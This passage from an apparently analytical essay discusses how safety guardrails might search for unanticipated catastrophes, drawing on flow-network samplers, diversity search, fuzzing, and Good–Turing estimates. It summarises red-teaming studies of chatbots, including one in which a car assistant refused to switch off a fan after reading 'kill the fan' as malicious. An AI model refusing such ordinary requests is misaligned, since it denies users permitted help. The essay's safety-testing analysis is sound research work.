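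They also generated short proteins that a classifier rated as likely to kill microbes. The paper says the boosted networks found more of them in every condition, but its table contradicts this. With the highest level of random exploration, a single network found 4,958 on average, one boosted version found 59,787, and another, which differs only in how it subtracts the earlier network's share, found 163. The results also varied enormously from run to run. Boosting can clearly help, but it is hard to predict which version will.

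Another paper from largely the same group uses a sharper rule. Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Avoid What You Know*, train an explorer network alongside the main one and forbid it any object for which

R̂(x) ≥ α × R(x).

Among the remaining objects, the explorer samples in proportion to reward, or to a power of it. With α at 0.2, the value they used for proteins, the explorer would ignore poisoning, since 0.03 is well above a fifth of 0.04. It would seek out hypothesis 4, since one in a billion is far below a fifth of 0.004. They object that the Teacher's mixed reward can send it back to regions the Student has already learned. In their protein test, the explorer led to about ten times as many distinct high-scoring results as the rival methods, including the Teacher.

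The most recent work divides the space among many networks. *Mixture of GFlowNets* (Younis, Viviano and colleagues, 2026) explains that giving a single network more computing power is a poor way to find rare modes, because a mode it reaches with probability ε takes about 1/ε samples to find, however many machines draw them. The method instead trains up to 64 networks together with a classifier that learns which network covers which region. Each network gets a higher reward for objects in its own region, and in the fuller version it also passes objects from other regions to the networks that cover them. In a plant-breeding problem with 1,024 equally good designs, the fuller version found 39%. Independent networks found 31% with the same total number of samples, and copies of one network trained in parallel found 20%.

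That is progress, but the problem was small. Each design has 20 yes-or-no choices, so there are about a million designs, and the networks drew 262 million samples. A program that listed every design would have found all 1,024 by checking less than half a percent as many. On a grid with a few tiny, isolated peaks, adding networks helped none of the methods, because the difficulty was reaching any peak. Searching for a single dangerous hypothesis with no dangerous neighbours would be more like searching that grid.

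Almost all of these results come from problems in which the researchers placed the modes themselves, so they could count the ones a method missed. For the protein tests they had no list of modes and counted distinct successes instead, but close variants of one protein can inflate that count. The designers of a guardrail would not have a list of modes or a laboratory test to identify successes.

These methods also only restore the target that somebody chose. If the target is the posterior, they can bring back hypotheses 4 and 5. If the target is the posterior multiplied by the narrow predicate's score, hypothesis 4 is extremely rare under the target, and a perfect Teacher will keep it rare.

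### The descriptor as a choice of what matters

da Silva, Souza and Lahlou (2026), in *Learning a Mixture of GFlowNets*, also divide the space among networks, but they choose the division by hand. They might split sets by size or causal graphs by the number of arrows. On one grid they tried a division that exactly separated the four best regions, which they could do only because they knew where those regions were. A cruder division by path length helped about as much, so the split need not match the answer. They leave it to future work to find good divisions automatically.

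A hand-chosen division is a descriptor, and exploration misses differences that its descriptor doesn't measure, just as harm-directed search misses harms that its predicate doesn't cover. Mouret and Clune acknowledge this limit when they call their stored solutions diverse "at least according to the dimensions of the feature space". The main objection to exploration is that if designers have to know which differences matter, they seem to need the same foresight they would need to write the predicate.

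The refrigerant example shows how far this is true. The table describes each hypothesis by its effect on people and the part of the world it affects.

| Hypothesis | Posterior | Effect on people | Part of the world affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Harmless | 0.940 | None | None |
| 2. Poisons people | 0.040 | Poisoning | Homes |
| 3. Catches fire | 0.015 | Burns | Homes |
| 4. Destroys the ultraviolet shield | 0.004 | Illness from ultraviolet | Stratosphere |
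| 5. Kills reefs but no people | 0.001 | None | Reefs |

Suppose MAP-Elites keeps the most plausible hypothesis in each cell. If the descriptor is the effect on people, hypotheses 1 and 5 share a cell, and the harmless gas hypothesis displaces the dead reefs hypothesis. The broad predicate missed the same hypothesis for the same reason. If the descriptor is the part of the world affected, hypotheses 4 and 5 both survive, but the poisoning hypothesis displaces the fire hypothesis. If the descriptor combines both features, all five hypotheses survive.

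The objection is correct, but choosing a descriptor takes less foresight than writing a predicate. To write a predicate that catches dead reefs, someone has to know that dead reefs are bad, while choosing the descriptor "part of the world affected" only requires knowing that reefs and kitchens are different places. Descriptors can therefore separate harms that nobody has yet recognised as harms, but only if the hypotheses mention them. If every hypothesis is about appliances and people, no descriptor will pick out a reef.

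Empty cells in the grid can also lead to new questions. The two features have four values each, which makes 16 cells, and the five hypotheses fill only five. Some of the other eleven are probably impossible, such as burns by way of the reefs. But the cell for "poisoning" and "reefs" suggests that the gas might build up in fish that people eat, which should be checked. Mouret and Clune note that a cell may stay empty because nothing can fill it or because the search failed to find something that does, and the algorithm can't determine which.

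Adding features until nothing important is left out multiplies the number of cells. Six features with ten values each give a million. An "other" category needs fewer cells, but it fails as soon as two things belong in it. If the effects on people were "none", "poisoning", "burns" and "other", hypothesis 4 would stay in the "other" cell only until the search replaced it with something more plausible, such as people suffocating in a closed room full of gas.

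A designer could instead use a language model to measure how far apart two hypotheses are in meaning, as the red-teaming researchers did with prompts. This avoids a hand-written list of features, but it still relies on the distinctions people tend to make in writing, and it may treat a new wording as a new idea. The descriptor could also be unrelated to subject matter, such as the number of causal steps between the action and its last predicted effect. Hypothesis 4 needs a long chain, so the prior, which favors short descriptions, gives it less weight. Reserving part of the search for long chains would partly correct for this without anyone having to think of ozone, but it would also let in many long, nonsensical hypotheses.

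### What breadth costs

A search that draws uniformly from the five hypotheses takes five draws on average to find hypothesis 5. Sampling from the posterior takes 1,000, and a search steered by the broad predicate takes about 53,600. Uniform sampling does this well only because the list is so short. With 10,000 hypotheses, it would take 10,000 draws on average to find any particular one. In general, uniform sampling finds a hypothesis in fewer draws than posterior sampling only if the hypothesis's posterior is below 1/N, where N is the number of hypotheses. Bengio's space of programs is infinite, so it has no uniform distribution to sample from.

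Drawing uniformly can be hard even in large finite spaces. In *Boosted GFlowNets*, Dall'Antonia and colleagues explain that there may be far too many finished objects to list, and that many combinations of parts aren't valid objects. For example, a random string of symbols is hardly ever a valid hypothesis about refrigerants.

The obvious remedy is to require plausibility. If the guardrail excludes every hypothesis with a posterior below 0.0005, at most 2,000 can remain, because their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. If only the five in the table remain, uniform sampling takes five draws again, even if the full space has 10,000 hypotheses.

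But the guardrail has to find those five first. If it generates hypotheses at random and throws away the implausible ones, it still generates 10,000 on average for each time it finds hypothesis 5. The requirement shortens the list that somebody must read, but doesn't reduce the number of hypotheses the guardrail must generate. To generate fewer, the guardrail needs a sampler that goes straight to plausible hypotheses, but that kind of sampler may have missing modes. The explorer of *Avoid What You Know* is useful here because it looks for plausible hypotheses that the main sampler has missed.

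A compromise is to flatten the posterior by sampling in proportion to a power of it below 1. With the square root, hypothesis 5 comes up about once in 44 draws instead of once in 1,000, and hypothesis 4 about once in 22. The gain shrinks as the number of far-fetched hypotheses grows. If the space also contains a million hypotheses with a posterior of one in a billion each, they take up almost all the draws under the square root, despite having only 0.1% of the total probability, and hypothesis 5 is back to about once in 1,000 draws. With ten million of them, it would come up about once in 10,000 draws, much less often than with no flattening.

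Any plausibility limit can also exclude the truth. The figure of 0.004 for hypothesis 4 is an illustration, and a guardrail weighted strongly toward published ideas might have produced a far lower figure in 1930.

### Someone has to review the results

Even if the search adds hypothesis 5 to its archive, the broad predicate still gives it a score of 0.001, so the guardrail still approves the refrigerant. Exploration can therefore sample a catastrophe that still goes unrecognised. Only a further review can catch it, in which people or a broader judge inspect the hypotheses for harm that the predicate did not flag.

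Review could help because people can often recognise a harm that they would never have put on a list. Someone who forgot about reefs when writing the predicate may object as soon as they read that the reefs will die. Reviewers need hypotheses they can read, so the ordinary-language statements in Bengio's 2026 design would suit review better than the computer programs in his earlier proposal.

At five minutes per hypothesis, one person can read about 100 in a working day, so 10,000 would take 100 days. An archive of at most 16 cells takes less than an hour and a half. Quality-diversity search produces a list short enough to read, which may be the best practical argument for using it in a guardrail. However, reviewers never see what the descriptor discarded, so if "part of the world affected" were the only feature, nobody would read about fire.

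Very little is known about how reliably reviewers would spot dangerous hypotheses. No test in the work on flow networks includes a review step, because the researchers decide beforehand what counts as a success. The nearest evidence comes from other kinds of inspection. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered images, similar to baggage scans, for target objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. Dangerous hypotheses would be rare in a broad archive, so reviewers might also miss many of them, although judging a written hypothesis is a different task from spotting an object.

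The history of the refrigerant is a single, rather mixed case. After Molina and Rowland published their hypothesis in 1974, other scientists took it seriously, and the United States banned most uses of the gases in spray cans in 1978, years before anyone reported a hole in the ozone layer. Manufacturers disputed the danger for much longer. Reviewers with no stake in the product would presumably see the harm sooner, and a company's own staff would be a poor choice as the only reviewers.

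A language model could read all 10,000 hypotheses. For each one, the designer could ask it who or what would be worse off and whether anyone could reasonably object, instead of whether the outcome fits a definition of harm. These questions are broader than any of the predicates above, but the model may not answer them well. In the tests by Yu and colleagues, commercial models were poor at noticing that none of the given categories fitted. And if the same model also generates the hypotheses, a gap in what it learned could affect both steps.

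A model could also screen the hypotheses and pass the most worrying ones to people. If it passed on half of the unrecognised catastrophes and people then caught 70% of those, the two steps together would catch 35%. A second reader with different training should help more than a second reading by the same person. For hypothesis 5, for example, a marine biologist would help more than another chemist.

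## What experiments comparing the two searches show

Software testers face much the same choice as the designer of a guardrail. They can concentrate a limited number of tests on situations where a system seems most likely to fail, or spread them over situations unlike those already tried. Testers have an advantage over the guardrail because they can run the system and see whether it fails. Several recent studies have compared the two approaches under equal budgets.

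*The Pursuit of Diversity* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2025) tested three agents trained by reinforcement learning, one that parks a car, one that drives around a track, and one that makes a simulated humanoid walk. *DREAMTEST* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the same three tasks. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots and in-car assistants. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studied robots and driving software that are expensive to test but have a cheaper stand-in, such as a simulator.

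| Study | What counts as a failure | How the study measures variety | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartlett and colleagues | The agent crashes, falls or misses its goal | Number of groups of failing runs with similar movements | Same hardware and time limits |
| Xu and colleagues | The car collides, doesn't park or leaves the road, or the humanoid falls | The same, with the failures divided into anything from 2 to 40 groups | 50 simulator tests |
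| Sorokin and colleagues | A language model judges the response unsafe, or a quality score falls below a set limit | Share of all groups of similar failures that appear in a sample | Two hours per search |
| Parashar and colleagues | A measure of danger reaches a limit that the user sets | Average distance between failing situations | A fixed number of tests on the expensive system, such as 170 |

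### More kinds of failure, but fewer failures

Bartlett and colleagues started from INDAGO, an earlier tool that looks only for failures. It trains a small neural network on records of the agent's training to predict how likely the agent is to fail in a given situation, such as a car park with certain spaces taken. A genetic search then recombines and alters situations to raise the predicted chance of failure. Their version, INDAGO-Nexus, also aims to stay far from the situations it has already selected.

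In parking, INDAGO-Nexus found 7 kinds of failure in the median run and INDAGO found 5, though INDAGO-Nexus found fewer failures overall (10 instead of 14.5). In driving, the medians were 5.5 and 3 kinds, but the results varied widely, with the middle half of the 50 runs spanning a range of six kinds. Both tools found only one kind in the walking task.

In parking, the gain from adding a diversity goal depended on which situation the tool tested. A search with two goals produces a set of compromises between them, and the tool has to choose one to test. It found up to seven kinds of failure when it chose a balanced compromise, but only three or four when it chose the situation most likely to fail, which is fewer than INDAGO found without a diversity goal. In driving, this choice made little difference.

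The driving results also bear on the choice of descriptor. The diversity goal applied to the shape of the track, but it made the way the car failed more varied than in INDAGO's results, not the tracks on which it failed. Bartlett and colleagues measured how evenly failures were spread over groups, on a scale where 100 is perfectly even. For the car's movements, the scores were 72 with the diversity goal and 34 without it. For the tracks, they were 57 and 62, a difference that was not statistically significant. The variety in what a search changes can therefore differ from the variety in what goes wrong, and a guardrail needs variety in what goes wrong.

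Sorokin and colleagues included random search in their comparison, which makes it easier to see what each part of their method contributes. Their guided search evolves test requests toward worse scores from the judge. Their two diversified versions also reward distance from earlier tests and regularly substitute new tests for those that don't produce failures. Random search picks the features of each request, such as its topic and tone, by chance. The following results are for tests of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, in which the failures were unsafe answers.

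| Search | Failures found in two hours | Groups of failures reached, in equal-sized samples |
|---|---|---|
| Guided | 216 | 58% |
| Diversified, new tests drawn at random | 96 | 74% |
| Diversified, new tests chosen for distance | 114 | 69% |
| Random | 77 | 76% |

Across all five systems, the guided search reached 72% of the groups on average, the diversified versions 77% and 78%, and random search 78%. The diversified versions thus produced no more variety than random search, though they usually found more failures in the same time. The paper's conclusion describes their detection rates as comparable to those of guided search. This is generous, because with the model GPT-OSS-120B, guided search found 155 failures on average and the diversified versions found 44 and 39.

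The percentages also come from samples of equal size, which the researchers used so that a search would not look more varied just because it had found more failures. This is a fair way to measure variety per failure, but a guardrail designer with a fixed budget needs to know the variety found per hour. Suppose that in the same number of hours, a guided search finds 200 failures of eight kinds and a random search finds 50 failures of seven kinds. A sample of 50 from the guided search might contain only six kinds, which would make the random search look better even though the guided search found more kinds.

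Parashar and colleagues examined what each part of their method does. In one task, a vision system has to detect vehicles in street scenes. The full method selects scenes unlike those already tested, keeps the ones in which it predicts a failure, and then picks from different groups of the remaining scenes.

| Version | Tests that failed, lower limit | Tests that failed, higher limit | Distance between failures |
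|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted failures only | 32% | 1% | 0.48 |
| Variety only | 11% | 2% | 0.91 |
| Full method | 24% | 3% | 0.78 |

The full method kept three quarters of the failures and most of the distance, so combining the two aims sacrificed less than one might expect. When the limit was raised to count only severe failures, the search that ignored variety went from best to worst at finding them, because its directed tests had mostly found mild failures. The difference was only one or two percentage points, too small to support a strong conclusion, but the researchers saw something similar with a four-legged robot. There, a rival method called BAMS found almost as many failures as theirs at the lowest limit but none at the highest, where about a fifth of their own tests still produced failures. That comparison used only two runs of 30 tests each.

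Average distance is a questionable measure of variety. If ten failures lie on a line from 0 to 1, with five at each end, the average squared distance between pairs is 0.56. If they are evenly spaced, it is 0.23. Two tight clumps therefore score more than twice as high as ten separate failures. Counting groups is a better way to measure how many types of catastrophe a search has found, although it is uncertain how finely to divide them.

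### A search that keeps finding the same crash

A better predictor of failure should help a harm-directed search, and Xu and colleagues found that it usually did, with one exception. Their predictor, DreamTest, uses records of the agent's training to learn how the agent behaves and how its surroundings respond. Given a new track, it predicts how several drives would unfold and estimates how likely each is to end in a crash. On average, it predicted failures more accurately than the five simpler predictors they tested it against.

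The researchers then used the DreamTest predictor in different searches on the driving task. A ranking search drew 3,000 new tracks and tested the 50 that DreamTest rated most dangerous. On average, it found 12.2 new failures, which fell into 4.8 groups. A genetic search used the same predictor and also ran 50 tests, but it started from tracks on which the agent had crashed during training. It found an average of 36.8 failures, but 33.0 were exact copies of crashes already on record. The remaining 3.8 fell into 1.1 groups.

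Xu and colleagues suggest that the genetic search stayed in the dangerous region around a known crash because the predictor recognised that region so well. Less accurate predictors give noisier scores, which might let a search drift away and find something else. They call this only one plausible explanation, and their figures support it only in part. In the same genetic search, the two least accurate predictors found 6.7 and 5.5 new failures, more than DreamTest. But the other three, which were also less accurate than DreamTest, found fewer than two each. The starting point may matter more than accuracy, because ranking used the same predictor but began with fresh tracks, and it did well without any diversity goal.

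For a guardrail, this suggests that a harm-directed search should not always start from known dangers. In the refrigerant example, small changes to the known leaks and fires would only have produced more leaks and fires, however accurate the harm predicate was.

Copied crashes may also have affected earlier results, because INDAGO and INDAGO-Nexus both start from recorded failures and may reproduce some of them. When Xu and colleagues counted only new failures in the parking task, INDAGO-Nexus found 5.7 in 50 tests, and a genetic search with INDAGO's predictor and no diversity goal found 5.4. These figures count individual failures, so they don't contradict the finding that INDAGO-Nexus produces more kinds of failure. They do mean that some of that gain may come from INDAGO-Nexus replaying old crashes more evenly than the tool it was compared with.

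Xu and colleagues also checked whether their conclusions depended on how they divided the failures. Under ranking in the driving task, several simpler predictors covered more groups than DreamTest when the failures were divided into a few broad groups, but DreamTest covered more when the groups were finer. Results from only one number of groups could therefore have favored either DreamTest or the simpler predictors.

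### Variety among recognised failures

All four studies used a definition of failure set before the search began. In the tests by Bartlett and by Xu, a car that swerves violently but stays on the track passes, so no search gets credit for finding the swerve. In their motion-planning task, Parashar and colleagues measured danger by how close in time the car came to a collision, so a car that blocked an ambulance to keep its distance from everyone would pass.

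The safety tests by Sorokin and colleagues are a partial exception, because they used a language model to judge whether answers were safe, and it could flag a harm that nobody had listed. But the requests came from 13 fixed categories of unsafe content, so the search had little chance of provoking such a harm. The same model guided the search and counted the failures. It was far from perfect, with an F1 score of 0.79 on labelled answers, and the study does not report how many unsafe answers it missed.

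In one part of that study, an engineer from BMW read groups of potential failures by a car assistant and sorted them into six types. In one type, the assistant refused to switch off a fan, apparently because it took the user's phrase "kill the fan" for a malicious request. This is encouraging for human review, since the engineer could name types of failure after seeing examples. But the engineer was sorting potential failures, and the exercise did not measure how many bad responses had gone unnoticed.

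These experiments are therefore evidence about unsampled failures. They suggest that a directed search usually finds more kinds of recognised failure when diversity is added, but fewer failures overall. They provide no evidence about unrecognised harms, because a search could have produced hundreds of them without changing its score.

### Reaching a fault and noticing it

Research on fuzzing separates the two problems more clearly. Fuzzing tests software by feeding a program large numbers of automatically generated inputs, many of them malformed, and watching for trouble. *Magma* (2020) is a collection of programs for comparing fuzzing tools. It contains 118 real bugs taken from older versions of seven widely used pieces of software and put back into newer versions. *Magma* distinguishes between reaching, triggering and detecting each bug.

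Suppose a program divides by a number that should never be zero. An input reaches the bug if it makes the program carry out the division, and triggers the bug if the number is zero. The fuzzer detects the bug if it registers a failure, such as a crash. A small piece of code next to each bug reports the first two events, whether or not the fuzzer detects the bug. The researchers therefore know about bugs that the fuzzer triggered but did not detect, which the four studies above could not measure.

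The same stages apply to the refrigerant. A search that produces "the gas drifts up to the stratosphere" has reached the danger but not triggered it. One that produces "the gas destroys the layer that blocks ultraviolet" has triggered it, but a guardrail with the narrow predicate still won't detect it. In the terms used earlier, a fault is unsampled if no input triggers it, and unrecognised if an input triggers it but the fuzzer doesn't detect it.

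Fuzzing can also be directed or broad. A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps any input that makes the program run code it hasn't run before, which amounts to novelty search with the executed code as the descriptor. A directed fuzzer is given lines of code that someone considers suspicious, for example because they have just changed, and prioritizes inputs that come closer to reaching them. In 2017 Marcel Böhme and colleagues introduced a directed fuzzer, AFLGo, and reported that it reached its targets and reproduced known crashes faster than the undirected fuzzer it was based on. That advantage depends on someone suspecting the right lines. If the bug is elsewhere, a coverage-guided fuzzer has a better chance of finding it.

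But *The Impact of Magma* (2026) warns that higher code coverage does not necessarily make a fuzzer more effective. A test input can run every line of a program, including a division, and still miss a bug that appears only when the divisor is zero. Likewise, a diversity-seeking search may fill every cell of its grid and produce a hypothesis about the stratosphere, but not the one about ozone.

With both kinds of fuzzer, a separate component called an oracle determines what counts as a fault, so it corresponds to the harm predicate. *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* (2022) notes that oracles range from simple crash detection to sanitizers, more sophisticated detectors that check for particular kinds of error while the program runs.

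The Heartbleed bug, made public in 2014, shows how much the oracle can matter. It was a flaw in OpenSSL, software that encrypts a large share of internet traffic. A computer could send a server a short message, greatly overstate its length, and ask for it back. The server would return the message followed by up to 64 kilobytes of adjacent memory, which could include passwords. Such a request triggers the bug every time, but the server normally keeps running, so a fuzzer that detects only crashes is likely to miss it. A sanitizer that checks every memory access stops the program at once. In 2015 the journalist Hanno Böck combined an ordinary fuzzer with such a sanitizer and found Heartbleed within about six hours.

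Here a better detector exposed a fault without a better search, just as the broad predicate exposes hypothesis 4 once a guardrail has generated it. Sanitizers still detect only the errors they were built to detect, so one that checks memory access would not flag a payroll program that pays everyone the wrong amount. The comparison also makes the guardrail look better than it is, because a forbidden memory access is a definite event, while a predicate broad enough to catch unfamiliar harms will also raise many false alarms.

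### Paying people to find confident mistakes

A detector can also be wrong with high confidence. Josh Attenberg, Panos Ipeirotis and Foster Provost addressed this problem in *Beat the Machine*, a project they first described in 2011. Their classifiers identified web pages containing material such as hate speech so that advertisers could avoid it. When such material is rare, checking a random sample of pages turns up few serious mistakes. Checking the pages on which the classifier has low confidence misses the mistakes it makes with high confidence.

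They therefore paid people on the internet to submit pages that the classifier would get wrong, and paid more when the classifier was more confident in its mistake. The participants found more errors than the usual methods did, and many more of the confident ones. The errors also tended to cluster in whole areas that the classifier had missed.

*Beat the Machine* is good evidence that people can find what a predicate fails to recognise when they have a reason to look for it. A guardrail's designers could offer a similar reward for plausible hypotheses that the predicate scores as harmless but a panel of judges considers catastrophic. However, the participants already knew what hate speech was and found unfamiliar examples of it. People have no such target when nobody has described the harm.

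### Withholding a category of harm

An experiment could better test whether a search finds unanticipated kinds of harm by hiding a known harm from it. Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues (2026) did part of this in *Evaluation-as-Search*, which tested assistants that answer questions about meetings. Their search generated 200 questions about each meeting and used earlier results to identify which kinds of question were hard for the assistant. A language model scored the answers for faithfulness to the transcript and for completeness, and a low score on either counted as a failure.

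The full search found failures in 7.1% of its questions, and a search that chose the type of question at random found them in 2.9%. When the researchers had the judge check only for faithfulness, the full search's rate fell to 5.2%, or from about 14 failures per meeting to about 10. They attribute the drop to accurate answers that left out something important, which this judge could not detect.

This could have happened because the search kept producing incomplete answers that the judge overlooked, or because it stopped producing them once they earned no credit. The reported rates don't show which explanation is right, but scoring the same answers again with the full judge would. If the full judge found 14 failures, the search had kept producing incomplete answers and the restricted judge had overlooked them. If it found ten, the restricted judge had also steered the search away from failures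 it couldn't detect.

The earlier test of a classifier trained without four topics measured only whether it noticed them, since no search had to generate the examples. A full experiment would count both what a search generates and what reviewers notice:

1. Choose a subject with, say, ten known categories of harm, and remove one of them from the predicate, along with any examples or wording that would give it away. Remove it from the descriptor as well.
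2. Run a harm-directed search, a diversity-seeking search and plain sampling from the posterior, all at the same cost.
3. Have judges who know about all ten categories inspect what each search generated, and count the withheld harms.
4. Give reviewers who don't know which category is missing only what each search would normally pass on to them, and count the withheld harms they notice.
5. Repeat the whole procedure with each of the other categories removed in turn.

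The experiment needs to count both the withheld harms each search generates and the ones reviewers notice, because the two counts can favor different searches. Suppose the diversity-seeking search generates 40 withheld harms among 10,000 hypotheses, and the directed search generates 4 among a much shorter list. If the reviewers have time for only 100 hypotheses, they might notice none of the 40 and three of the 4. A researcher who counted only the generated harms would then wrongly recommend the diversity-seeking search, even though reviewers noticed more harms from the directed search.

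A comparison of the two searches at equal cost has to include the reviewers' time. If generating and checking a hypothesis costs one cent and a reviewer spends five minutes on it at 60 dollars an hour, reviewing one hypothesis costs as much as generating and checking 500. Two searches that generate the same number of hypotheses may therefore differ greatly in cost, depending on how many they send to a reviewer.

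The refrigerant example suggests that the difference could be large, since a search directed by the narrow predicate was far less likely than plain sampling to generate hypothesis 4. But the narrow predicate gave that hypothesis a very low score, and a real predicate may score a withheld harm higher if it resembles the harms still covered. The experiment should therefore also remove whole families of related categories. If it withheld only warehouse fires and left kitchen fires in the predicate, directed search would look far better at finding new kinds of harm than it is.

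The experiment would also need many repetitions, because withheld harms would be rare. If one search generated four and the other nine, the difference could easily be due to chance.

The hardest problem is that the withheld harm would already be known. The experimenters would have chosen it from a list, and it would have appeared in the training data of a language model used to generate hypotheses. Both would make the searches look more effective than they are. Researchers could reduce the training data problem by asking a language model trained only on text from before 1930 what might go wrong if a company sold the new refrigerant around the world. But there may be too little text from that period to train a very capable model, and the people reviewing its answers would still have heard of the ozone hole.

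## Estimating what remains and dividing the budget

The results of a search give some idea of how many kinds of catastrophe it has missed, though not what they are. If many kinds have turned up only once, the next draws will probably bring more new ones. If every kind has turned up dozens of times, the sampler probably has few new ones left to produce.

The statistician I. J. Good published an estimate based on this idea in 1953. As Han, Niles-Weed and colleagues (2025), in *Besting Good–Turing*, recount, it came out of his work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, where the Allies broke German codes. The Good–Turing estimate is

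P(next draw is of a new type) ≈ f₁ / n,

where n is the number of draws and f₁ is the number of types that have appeared exactly once. If 1,000 hypotheses include 12 such singletons, the chance that the next hypothesis is of a new type is about 1.2%.

To see why this works, suppose a type comes up with probability p on each draw. The chance that n draws miss it and the next one produces it is p(1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that it appears exactly once in n draws, divided by n, is p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. For a rare type these are almost equal, so the number of types seen once, divided by n, estimates the chance that the next draw is a new type. On average the estimate is too high by at most 1/n.

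Statisticians call the total probability of the unseen types the missing mass. A missing mass of 1.2% could be one type or a thousand much rarer ones. A formula by the statistician Anne Chao gives a rough minimum for the number of unseen types, f₁² / (2f₂), where f₁ is the number of types seen exactly once and f₂ the number seen exactly twice. With 12 types seen once and four seen twice, it gives 18.

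The margin of error can be large. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a bound from 2003 that holds for any set of probabilities. With probability at least 1 − γ, the estimate is off by no more than

1/n + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ) / n).

For 1,000 draws and 95% confidence, the margin is 16 percentage points, so the bound guarantees only that the true figure is below about 17%. Narrowing the margin to one percentage point would take about 260,000 draws.

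That bound allows for the worst case and requires the number of draws to be fixed in advance. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) derive a bound that developers can check after every test. They picture a gambler who bets that the missing mass is below some level, gains a little whenever a test shows nothing new, and loses whenever a new kind of failure appears. If the gambler gets rich, the missing mass is probably below that level. They tried the bound on records of coding agents whose failures fell into 538 categories. It was tighter than the Good–Turing bounds they compared it with, but it still took 3,045 sessions on average to certify that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%.

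### What the estimate leaves out

The Good–Turing estimate describes the sampler that produced the draws. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied it to fuzzing by treating each test input as a captured animal and each program path as a species. He ran AFL, a coverage-guided fuzzer, on image-processing software. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, AFL had taken 447 paths exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was about seven in a million. Böhme notes that such figures cover only the inputs AFL can generate.

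For the refrigerant, a search can therefore look finished when it isn't. After 1,000 draws, a search steered by the narrow predicate has probably produced neither hypothesis 4 nor hypothesis 5. Each draw has only about a 0.01% chance of producing one of them, so the missing mass is tiny, but their combined posterior is 0.5%, fifty times as much. A hypothesis that the sampler produces once in a billion draws adds only one billionth to the estimate, however plausible it is.

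The estimate also assumes that the sampler's probabilities stay the same during the search. AFL's probabilities change, because it keeps any input that does something new and makes altered copies of it, which makes neighbouring paths more likely. The number of paths seemed to be levelling off at about 3,000 shortly before the sixth hour, but then it jumped. At 12 hours, Chao's formula implied a total of about 6,400 paths. After a week, AFL had found 5,392, and the estimated total was 5,408.

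Böhme explains that a program may do nothing interesting until an input contains the right "magic number", such as a code that identifies the file type. Finding it opens up many new paths at once, just as a survey of the world's rainforests would find many new species when it reached Madagascar. In a search for hypotheses, the idea that the gas stays in the air for decades could have the same effect, because every hypothesis about the upper atmosphere builds on it. Böhme found that the estimate's bias shrinks as discoveries slow down, so the estimate is least reliable early on, when a guardrail with a small budget would have to use it.

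A diversity-seeking search that steers away from its earlier finds causes a worse problem, because its estimate could stay near 100% even when little is left to find. Böhme excludes the extreme case, tools designed to take a new path with every input, because almost everything they find is a singleton.

Li and colleagues offer a partial remedy. They count each new failure as P/Q failures instead of one, where P is the test's probability under the distribution that matters and Q is its probability under the sampler. Testers must know this ratio and keep it from exceeding some limit B, which they can do by drawing a share 1/B of the tests from the distribution that matters (a fifth if B is 5). A guardrail would have to use its network's approximation of the posterior for P, so the correction would undo the effect of steering the search but would not reveal modes the network had missed.

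Like coverage, the estimate depends on how people divide the results into types. Suppose that eight of the 12 singletons are leaks and fires described in unusual words. Merging them with the other leaks and fires reduces the estimate from 1.2% to 0.4%. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) also reports that unmerged paraphrases increase the number of singletons, and therefore treats its figures as upper limits. If every failure counts as its own type, the estimate never falls below the failure rate. Even specialists disagree about types. Böhme cites a study in which taxonomists were right only 60% of the time when asked whether two pictures showed the same species of bumblebee.

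Finally, an estimate of undiscovered harms counts only what somebody recognises as harm. Böhme says his guarantees hold only as far as the detector identifies faults correctly. Li and colleagues allow a cheap, imperfect judge, such as a language model, provided every true failure has some minimum chance of being checked against the correct answer. One version of their method cut the number of correct labels needed from 3,045 to 896, but raised the number of sessions from 3,045 to 8,943. If a review uses as much of the budget as 500 draws, as in the earlier example, this saves more than two thirds of the budget. But a language model supplied the labels that counted as correct in these experiments. A harm that nobody recognises has no correct answer to check against, and the dead reefs of hypothesis 5 would add nothing to the estimate under the broad predicate however often they appeared.

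One sighting may not be enough even for a harm that people can recognise, because a reviewer who notices such harms half the time will miss half the types seen only once. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extends the estimate to types that a system has seen fewer than some minimum number of times, which suits this problem better.

### A model of the split

The estimate gives a rough idea of what one sampler has left to find, but a guardrail also requires a decision about how many draws to give each kind of search. The model below illustrates that decision, and all its numbers are invented.

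Suppose that catastrophes the predicate recognises carry 0.9 of the expected loss and unrecognised ones carry 0.1. The guardrail has 1,000 draws, d for directed search and e for exploration. Directed search misses the recognised catastrophes with probability exp(−d/100). Exploration generates the unrecognised ones with probability 1 − exp(−e/1000), so it works ten times more slowly, and review then notices them with probability r. Each search finds only its own kind. The expected loss that remains is

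0.9 × exp(−d/100) + 0.1 × (1 − r × (1 − exp(−e/1000))).

If one more directed draw would reduce this loss by more than one more exploratory draw, the guardrail should move a draw from exploration to directed search, and vice versa. At the best split, unless one search gets everything, the two gains are equal:

0.009 × exp(−d/100) = 0.0001 × r × exp(−e/1000).

Suppose r is 0.5. The first directed draw reduces the loss by about 0.009 and the first exploratory draw by about 0.00005, so the directed draw is about 180 times as effective. Each directed draw reduces the gain from the next by about 1%, so after 519 directed draws, another one would reduce the loss by about as much as the first exploratory draw. From then on, the guardrail should make ten exploratory draws for every directed one, because ten exploratory draws also reduce the gain from exploration by about 1%. Dividing the remaining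 481 draws this way gives totals of about 563 directed and 437 exploratory.

| Chance that review notices the harm (r) | Directed draws | Exploratory draws | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 0.067 |
| 0.5 | 563 | 437 | 0.086 |
| 0.05 | 772 | 228 | 0.099 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0.100 |

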